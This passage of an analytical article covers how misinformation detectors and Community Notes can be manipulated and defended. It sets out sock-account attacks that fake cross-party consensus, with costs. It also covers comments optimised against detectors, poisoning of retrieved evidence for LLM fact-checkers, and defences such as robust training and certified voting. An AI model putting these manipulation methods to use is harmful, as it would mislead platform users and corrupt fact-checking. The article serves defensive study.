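| Spammer | 0.1 | 0.9 | 3% |
| Unknown, equally likely to be any of these | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20% |

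If the algorithm starts from this mix of users, a flag from an account with no record has no effect, and a platform would want to treat throwaway accounts that way. Even a known spammer's flags are useful, because the spammer is reliably wrong.

Detective has to send some flagged stories to experts to estimate how accurate the users who flagged them are. Tschiatschek and colleagues proved that an algorithm which always relies on its single best estimate of each user can go on making avoidable mistakes indefinitely. It may keep following a user who is right slightly more than half the time and never gather the evidence that another user is always right. Detective instead draws each user's accuracy at random from the range that fits their record so far, so experts occasionally review stories flagged by users with little track record. If such a story turns out to be true, the review wastes an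 expert's time but the story isn't blocked.

The test used a real Facebook network of 4,039 people, with simulated stories and flags. In each of 100 rounds, 25 new stories appeared and experts reviewed five. Detective performed almost as well as a hypothetical system given the list of false stories, and it stayed effective even when most users were spammers. An algorithm that gave every user's flags equal weight got worse as the number of spammers rose.

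Those spammers were easier to handle than real attackers would be. They were wrong 90% of the time from the beginning and never changed their behaviour. A patient attacker would flag stories accurately until an account had a good record, then use it to flag a true story. One such flag could raise the story's estimated probability of being false from 20% to 69%. Experts also reviewed one story for every five that appeared, a far larger share than fact-checkers manage on a large platform.

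Facebook has used a similar idea. In August 2018 the *Washington Post* reported that the company had begun giving users who reported false news a trust score between zero and one. If fact-checkers confirmed a user's reports, that user's later reports could count for more than those of someone who reported indiscriminately. Facebook denied that it kept a general reputation score for its users and said the process was meant to stop people from gaming the reporting system. The score applied to reports, so it isn't evidence that Facebook weighted disbelieving comments by who posted them.

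### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes uses ratings, and it asks more of them than accuracy. A note appears only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. The central model, which X and Meta share, predicts the rating that a user u gives a note n as

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general average, i_u is how generously the user tends to rate, and f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the user and the note on a single scale. The algorithm learns all of these from past ratings. If only one side likes a note, the viewpoint term accounts for most of its support. The remaining support is i_n, the note's own helpfulness, which normally has to reach 0.40.

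Six throwaway accounts that all behave alike would therefore achieve little. But *Gaming Consensus* shows that an attacker can first make the accounts appear to disagree, because an account's viewpoint comes from its past ratings and the attacker chooses those ratings. In a simulation on X's data, 100 accounts that each rated 100 notes covered most of the usual range of viewpoints. They could then support the same note and look like a cross-party consensus.

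The attack needs fewer ratings when a note already scores higher for helpfulness. Fewer than ten ratings were enough for up to 31.6% of all notes below the threshold, but for at most 1% of those in the lowest quarter by helpfulness. Ten accounts with acceptable phone numbers would cost about $30 for a month, and casting the ratings would add about 50 cents.

These results cover only the central model. X also looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes together, checks scores with the most active 0.1% of raters left out, and requires at least four helpful ratings from each side. In response to the research, X added another check, which recalculates a note's score using only ratings that X requested from contributors. If the two scores differ too much, the note doesn't appear. An attacker who had a 1% chance of receiving each request would need about 100 times as many accounts, raising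 the cost per note to roughly $3,000.

This check wouldn't work for comments if the platform sampled those already under a post, because a random sample has the same expected ratio of hostile to genuine comments as the full set. The platform would have to invite randomly chosen users to respond. In the toy detector, with equal weights, an attacker would then need to control about 38% of the invited accounts, and so typically about 38% of all eligible accounts, instead of six accounts.

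Attackers can also suppress accurate notes. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* tested the filter that removes raters who often disagree with the final result. In simulations with 10,750 raters, the filter worked when bad raters were rare but failed when they reached about 12%, because they had shifted the consensus it uses as its standard. X has about 1.5 million raters, so 12% would be 180,000 accounts, which would cost about $540,000 a month at $3 each. Manipulating a few chosen notes is a more realistic threat than disabling the whole system.

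Requiring agreement also keeps accurate corrections from appearing. DiResta describes a claim that officials had rigged the vote count against Spencer Pratt in the Los Angeles mayoral election. Fact-checkers responded quickly, and people and AI programs proposed notes, but none of the notes passed the rating process.

Many notes also wait for ratings that never come. The model in effect starts every note with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness, much like the constant added to the toy detector. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that this requires

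average adjusted rating ≥ 0.40 × (1 + 8.97/k)

for a note with k ratings, after adjusting for each rater's generosity and viewpoint. The bar is 0.76 with ten ratings and 0.44 with 100. This makes it harder for a few coordinated accounts to publish a note, but of 529,847 waiting notes that met the model's other conditions, about a third would have passed if their average had held as more ratings came in.

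Laprevotte proposes publishing a note when its support is at least as strong and its opposition at least as weak as those of several notes X has already published. The rule limits the weight of any single rater and checks that one more strongly negative rating wouldn't reverse the decision. This check covers added opposition but not fabricated support. On notes from November 2025 to August 2026, the rule added 35,945 publications, which a random sample of raters judged about as helpful as those that only X's system published. Publishing notes based on fewer ratings could make false consensus easier to create if X dropped its other checks.

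Meta has not found an easy balance either. According to Laprevotte, the company publishes 6% of proposed notes and considers its system too slow and too vulnerable to manipulation to expand to more countries.

### Finding bots and coordinated accounts

A platform can also look for accounts that act together and reduce their combined weight, for example by counting all their comments as one.

AI-written campaigns are harder to find because their comments don't repeat one another. *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026) looks for them by combining weak evidence from many messages. Grimme inserted GPT-written messages into real streams of posts and tested several detectors on single messages, of which RoBERTa did best. Grouping the results by user, time and topic then revealed the simulated campaigns. In posts about the 2024 US presidential election, the method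 found growing amounts of AI-written content and coordinated activity. Nobody has a complete list of the real campaigns in such data, so researchers can measure error rates reliably only on campaigns they have planted.

Accuracy on single posts gives a rough idea of how well grouping posts by account could work. Against a fine-tuned GPT-4o, the best detector that Dawkins and colleagues tested classified 71.6% of posts correctly. If it judged 21 posts from each account and went with the majority, it would classify about 98% of accounts correctly, assuming it is equally accurate on people and machines and its errors are independent.

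Among 10,000 accounts of which 100 are bots, even that would identify about 98 bots but wrongly flag about 173 people. The mistakes probably aren't independent either, since someone who writes formally will look suspicious in post after post. If an account posts one hostile comment and disappears, the platform has no other comments to combine it with, so it would have to group comments by story and time instead.

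A platform that groups commenters this way can mistake honest cooperation for an attack. Suppose the eight genuine commenters in the toy example all followed a link from a fact-checker's newsletter, and the platform counted them as one. A single hostile comment from an established account would then change the verdict.

Publishing the grouping rules would help attackers avoid them, but keeping them secret is weak protection. In *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, Christiano (2016) compares reputation systems that depend on secret algorithms to cryptography before formal proofs of security, and proposes a system with a provable guarantee.

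### Identity checks

Even a modest identity check makes it much more expensive for one person to hold many accounts. X requires people who rate notes to verify a phone number from a trusted carrier. *Gaming Consensus* estimates that such a number costs $3 a month, about 30 times the price of an ordinary X verification, so six accounts would cost $18 instead of 60 cents. That might deter someone who wants to manipulate thousands of posts, but not someone who stands to profit from a single false story about a bank.

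Stricter checks would cost attackers more but, as *Gaming Consensus* notes, would also exclude legitimate contributors. People without a passport, a long-term phone contract or a stable address would find it hardest to take part. The checks would also establish only that accounts belong to different people, who could still be paid to post hostile comments.

Anonymity matters most when a comment puts its author at risk. In the earlier example of a newspaper that correctly reports pollution from a factory, the best-informed reader may be an employee who would lose their job for confirming the report. That employee would probably use a new account with no name or history, which looks exactly like a throwaway account.

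Optional verification is a reasonable compromise. Everyone could still comment, but the detector would give full weight to comments from verified accounts and cap the combined weight of the rest. A third party could check documents and tell the platform only that the person hasn't registered before, so neither the platform nor other users would learn the person's name. The factory employee would still have to trust the third party to keep the record from the employer. An employee who didn't trust it could still warn other readers from an unverified account, but the detector would give the comment a weight of 0.2.

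## Training and voting methods that make detectors sturdier

A developer can also change the detector so that the hostile comments it still reads do less damage. Robust training gives the detector examples of hostile comments with the correct verdicts. Voting and medians limit how far a few comments can move the result. Robust training shows much larger gains in experiments, but only voting comes with a proof.

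### How CogniDir trains

Tong and colleagues generate their three types of hostile comment (fact distortion, logical confusion and emotional manipulation) and train CogniDir with up to six of these comments per post. Training starts with equal numbers of each type. After every round, they test the detector on three validation sets, each containing only one type, and use the results to set the mix for the next round.

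For each type j, they record the detector's accuracy a_j and a typical probability q_j that it gave to the correct verdict (the geometric mean over the posts). The weakness score combines the two:

s_j = −a_j log q_j − (1 − a_j) log(1 − q_j)

With natural logarithms, a detector that is right 90% of the time and typically gives the correct verdict a probability, q, of 0.9 scores 0.33. One that is right 60% of the time scores 0.67 if q is 0.6, and 0.87 if confident mistakes have pulled q down to 0.3. The score can't distinguish the first detector from one that is right only 10% of the time with q at 0.1, which also scores 0.33, but CogniDir's reported accuracies never fell nearly that low.

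The next round's share for each type is

p_j = (s_j + 1) / sum of (s_k + 1)

where the sum covers all three types. The table works through invented scores of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9.

| Type | Weakness score | Share | Share of six comments | After rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact distortion | 0.3 | 27.1% | 1.625 | 2 |
| Logical confusion | 0.6 | 33.3% | 2.000 | 2 |
| Emotional manipulation | 0.9 | 39.6% | 2.375 | 2 |

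CogniDir rounds each type's share down to a whole number of comments and gives any leftover comment to the type with the largest fraction. Here the leftover goes to fact distortion, which the detector already handles best. Emotional manipulation gets no extra practice, although its weakness score is three times as high. The mix stays at two comments of each type until the largest and smallest shares differ by more than one comment. With the other scores unchanged, emotional manipulation would need a score above 1.14 to change the mix.

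Tong and colleagues don't publish the scores from their own training. If the detector's confidence had matched its accuracy early in training (0.82, 0.69 and 0.59), the scores would have been 0.47, 0.62 and 0.68, and the mix would again have been two of each. Confident mistakes could have spread the scores further apart.

### Whether the changing mix explains the gains

Robust training restored CogniDir's F1 under attack to about its level without an attack. The table also includes two altered versions of the method, one with random numbers in place of the weakness scores and the other with a softmax in place of the allocation rule.

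| F1 | Weibo16 | Weibo20 | RumourEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.955 | 0.936 | 0.822 |
| Attack, before robust training | 0.792 | 0.728 | 0.552 |
| Attack, random scores | 0.821 | 0.792 | 0.613 |
| Attack, softmax allocation | 0.855 | 0.834 | 0.692 |
| Attack, full method | 0.945 | 0.947 | 0.812 |

Another version, which left out the generated comments, scored exactly the same as the detector before robust training, presumably because there was nothing left to train on.

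On these figures, random scores lowered performance by an average of 16 points and the softmax by 11. These losses are surprisingly large, since the changes may barely alter the mix of comments. Random scores between 0 and 1 would also round to two comments of each kind about five times in six. A softmax of the scores in the worked example would give one, two and three comments, so it responds more strongly to weakness than CogniDir's own rule, yet it did worse. Chance is unlikely to explain this, since the full method's results had a standard deviation of at most 0.015 over three runs.

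The ablation lacks the most useful comparison, a detector trained on a fixed mix of two comments of each type. If that detector matched the full method, the gains would come from training on hostile comments rather than from changing the mix. Tong and colleagues credit the changing mix with narrowing the accuracy gap between comment types from 0.23 to 0.08. But the detector had the most room to improve on emotional manipulation, so the gap could have narrowed under a fixed mix too.

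### What the detector may have learned

The same three language models wrote the hostile comments for training and for testing, so a detector could learn to recognise the models' phrasing instead of learning to discount bad arguments. Tong and colleagues checked for this by using only Qwen to write both sets of comments. F1 under attack on RumourEval then rose to 0.924, above the 0.822 without an attack. They acknowledge that shortcuts specific to Qwen may have contributed.

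Tong and colleagues mixed the three models to reduce this problem, and CogniDir's score on RumourEval fell back to 0.812. After robust training, two other detectors still scored higher under attack than they originally had with no attack. dEFEND rose from 0.648 to 0.687 and L-Defense from 0.610 to 0.709. The test set is small, but hostile comments shouldn't make a detector more accurate. Tong and colleagues state that they did not exhaustively test comments from unseen models or unseen instructions.

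The detector may learn another shortcut. Comments that mislead readers either cast doubt on true stories or vouch for false ones. If every hostile comment in training does this, the detector can learn to predict the opposite of what such comments suggest. An attacker who realised this could demote a true story by praising it in the same style. Tong and colleagues don't report a separate score for the trained detector on posts with only genuine comments, where this shortcut would do harm. A direct test would be to add comments that support the truth in the hostile style.

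Some of the reported improvements can't come from training. The results include scores after "robust training" for four language models that, according to the paper, received no training for the task. Qwen's score on Weibo16 rises from 0.282 to 0.716. With greedy decoding, an unchanged model should normally give the same answer to the same input, yet all 12 scores in that setting rise, by 0.017 to 0.034. Something else must have changed between the two measurements, perhaps the instructions. If it also changed for the trained detectors, it could explain part of their gains.

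### Learning from experts' corrections

Wan and colleagues tried updating detectors after an attack had begun. They assumed that experts would correct some of a detector's mistakes, and retrained it on the corrected posts. They used 1% to 10% as much data as the original training and went through it only once, to imitate a platform that has to respond quickly.

This defence was the most effective of the three, but the average gains were small. BERT recovered 1.9% when Mistral had reversed the stance of existing comments and 1.7% when it had added supportive ones, about a fifth of what BERT had lost in each attack. The largest gains were on single datasets. On Twitter16, F1 rose by 17.9% for BERT and 36.9% for DeBERTa when the comments were written as if by the post's publisher. GET, which the attacks had barely affected, improved only slightly.

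Wan and colleagues estimate that updating a detector takes corrected data equal to about 6–7% of the original training set. For their version of GossipCop, that is roughly 130 to 150 posts, or two weeks' work at the ten fact-checks a day that Meta's US programme once managed. But an attacker can fine-tune a new comment-writing model in a few hours. The platform also can't easily tell when to stop updating, because it has no spare labelled posts to check the result on.

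Updating a detector also gives attackers a chance to corrupt its training data. *PGNNCert*, the method in *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025), limits the damage by dividing the training data into fixed parts, training a separate classifier on each and having the classifiers vote. A small amount of corrupted data can then affect only a few votes.

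### Medians and simple votes

A platform can also make a detector sturdier without hostile examples by changing how it combines comment scores. In the toy detector, which uses the mean, six hostile comments outweigh eight genuine ones. If it used the median (the middle score) instead, seven hostile comments would have no effect. An eighth would move the median to −0.35, halfway between the hostile score of −1 and the genuine score of +0.3, and change the verdict.

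| Genuine comments | Hostile comments needed: mean | Hostile comments needed: median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 6 | 8 |
| 80 | 51 | 80 |

The median gives no extra protection to new posts, and a well-informed minority can have no effect on it. In the immigrant neighbourhood example, the five readers who score zero outnumber the three residents who know the story is false. The median is therefore zero, and the probability of "false" is 60% instead of 73%.

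Wan and colleagues tested a detector that judges the post once with each comment separately and takes the majority verdict. In the toy detector, eight hostile comments would tie the vote and nine would win it, but one account could post all nine.

Voting helped dEFEND on eight of ten datasets when the attack repeated one comment, and on seven when Mistral wrote as the publisher, with average gains of 2.3 and 1.8 points. It lowered dEFEND's score by 2.9 points when half the comments were missing. It didn't raise the average for BERT or GET against any manipulation. These detectors were trained on whole discussions, which may be why they did poorly with one comment at a time. Voting also takes a lot of computation, since a post with 1,200 comments needs 1,200 separate judgements.

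### When a vote comes with a guarantee

Suppose a platform sorts comments into five groups, runs the detector once on each group together with the article, and takes the majority verdict. If all five runs return "false", two added comments can't change the verdict, because each affects only the group it joins and at least three votes for "false" remain. Three added comments might reverse it.

The guarantee requires a fixed number of groups and a rule that always assigns a given comment to the same group, whatever else people post. A hash function can do this by turning each comment's ID into a group number. Dividing the list of comments into five equal blocks would not work, because one new comment can move others into different blocks and change several votes.

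*AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) proves a general version for graph neural networks. A verdict can survive changes to half as many votes as its winning margin, rounded down, with a small adjustment for ties. A 5–0 vote survives two changed votes, a 4–1 vote one and a 3–2 vote none. The proof holds even if the attacker knows everything about the detector. It also covers attacks that use whole accounts, because the method can send everything an account does to the same group. An account that posts a hundred comments then affects only one vote, although three accounts could still affect three.

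The guaranteed number of comments can be lower than the number a plain average withstands. If the eight genuine comments in the toy example fall into groups of two, two, two, one and one, an attacker who knows the grouping can flip three groups with four comments, whereas flipping the average takes six. But the figure of six assumes that no comment scores below −1. The guarantee holds without that assumption, which matters when an attacker has optimised comments against a substitute detector.

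Voting helps most on new posts. With no other comments, each group votes on the article's text alone, and in the toy detector all five vote "false". One hostile comment then flips one vote instead of the whole verdict, so the attacker must flip three votes to change the result.

More groups give a stronger guarantee. With 101 groups, a unanimous verdict survives 50 hostile accounts. An attacker would need at least 51 to overturn it, and verifying that many on X costs only about $5. But most of those groups would contain no comments under a typical post, so the detector would behave almost like a content-only one. Li and Wang found the same trade-off between robustness and ordinary accuracy. On a network of Amazon products, 80 groups lowered accuracy from 0.72 to 0.68 and raised the test time from 1.1 to 107 seconds.

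This kind of guarantee also holds when the verdict is wrong. If all five groups wrongly vote "true", the reader who points out that a president can't grant citizenship can change only one vote, so the verdict stays "true".

Platforms have many posts to protect at once. A separate guarantee for each is too pessimistic because it assumes that the attacker can aim every fake account at every target in the way that harms it most. Lai, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks*, calculate one guarantee for a whole set of targets. On Citeseer, a network of scientific papers, this raised the share of targets they could certify from 0.0% to 81.2% when the number of fake nodes equaled 5% of the network.

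Similar methods exist for language models that search for documents before they answer. According to *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), RobustRAG isolates the documents from one another and certifies the answer as long as only a limited number are corrupt. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) adds information about each source's reliability, much like source weighting. *PRA-RAG* (2026) combines small samples of the documents, but its default test has only one poisoned text among eight, while the toy attack puts six hostile comments among fourteen.

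No published work appears to apply any of these proofs to a misinformation detector that reads comments. The arithmetic would carry over easily, but it is harder to establish how often real detectors reach verdicts by wide enough margins for the guarantee to be useful.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Defences without a proof of robustness have often failed once attackers studied them. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes how Carlini and Wagner broke ten methods for detecting manipulated inputs by optimising against whatever each one measured. Athalye and colleagues later examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven only made attacks harder to calculate, and that attacks designed for those seven broke them.

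An attack adapted to the detector can keep much of its success rate against a defence that the attacker hasn't studied. *Fact2Fiction* (2025) describes an attack that plants false evidence tailored to how a fact-checking system breaks a claim into smaller questions. A filter for malicious evidence cut the success rate of a general-purpose attack from 33.5% to 10.0%, but cut that of the tailored attack only from 42.4% to 26.0%. The general-purpose texts were easier to find because they were unusually similar to one another.

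Learned weights are vulnerable in the same way. *RumorGuard* (Xia and Jia, 2026) trains a detector to score how informative each reply is and to rely on the highest-scoring ones. This should help against irrelevant chatter, but a hostile commenter can use a substitute model to find comments that score highly.

Developers can train a detector against an attacker that adapts to it. *RADAR* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this with rewritten news articles. In each of five rounds, a language model altered the facts in real articles, received an explanation of what had made the changes detectable, and tried again, while the detector trained on the results. The detector's AUC reached 74–76%, three to seven points higher than that of a detector trained against an attacker that never changed. Against GPT-5.3 Instant, which wasn't used in training, its AUC fell to 69–70% but stayed three to six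 points above the other detector's. Ma and colleagues didn't repeat the runs to measure chance variation, and nobody seems to have published the same experiment for comments.

Their detector gained more from evidence than from training with the adaptive attacker. Letting it look up related news reports raised its AUC by 7 to 15 points. Someone who can only post comments can't alter those reports, so a platform could use them to rely less on comments, but it would then have to protect the collection of reports. *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (2026) cites a catalogue of 53 attacks on fact-checking systems. Fewer than a quarter have a matching defence, and attacks on retrieved evidence are among the least defended.
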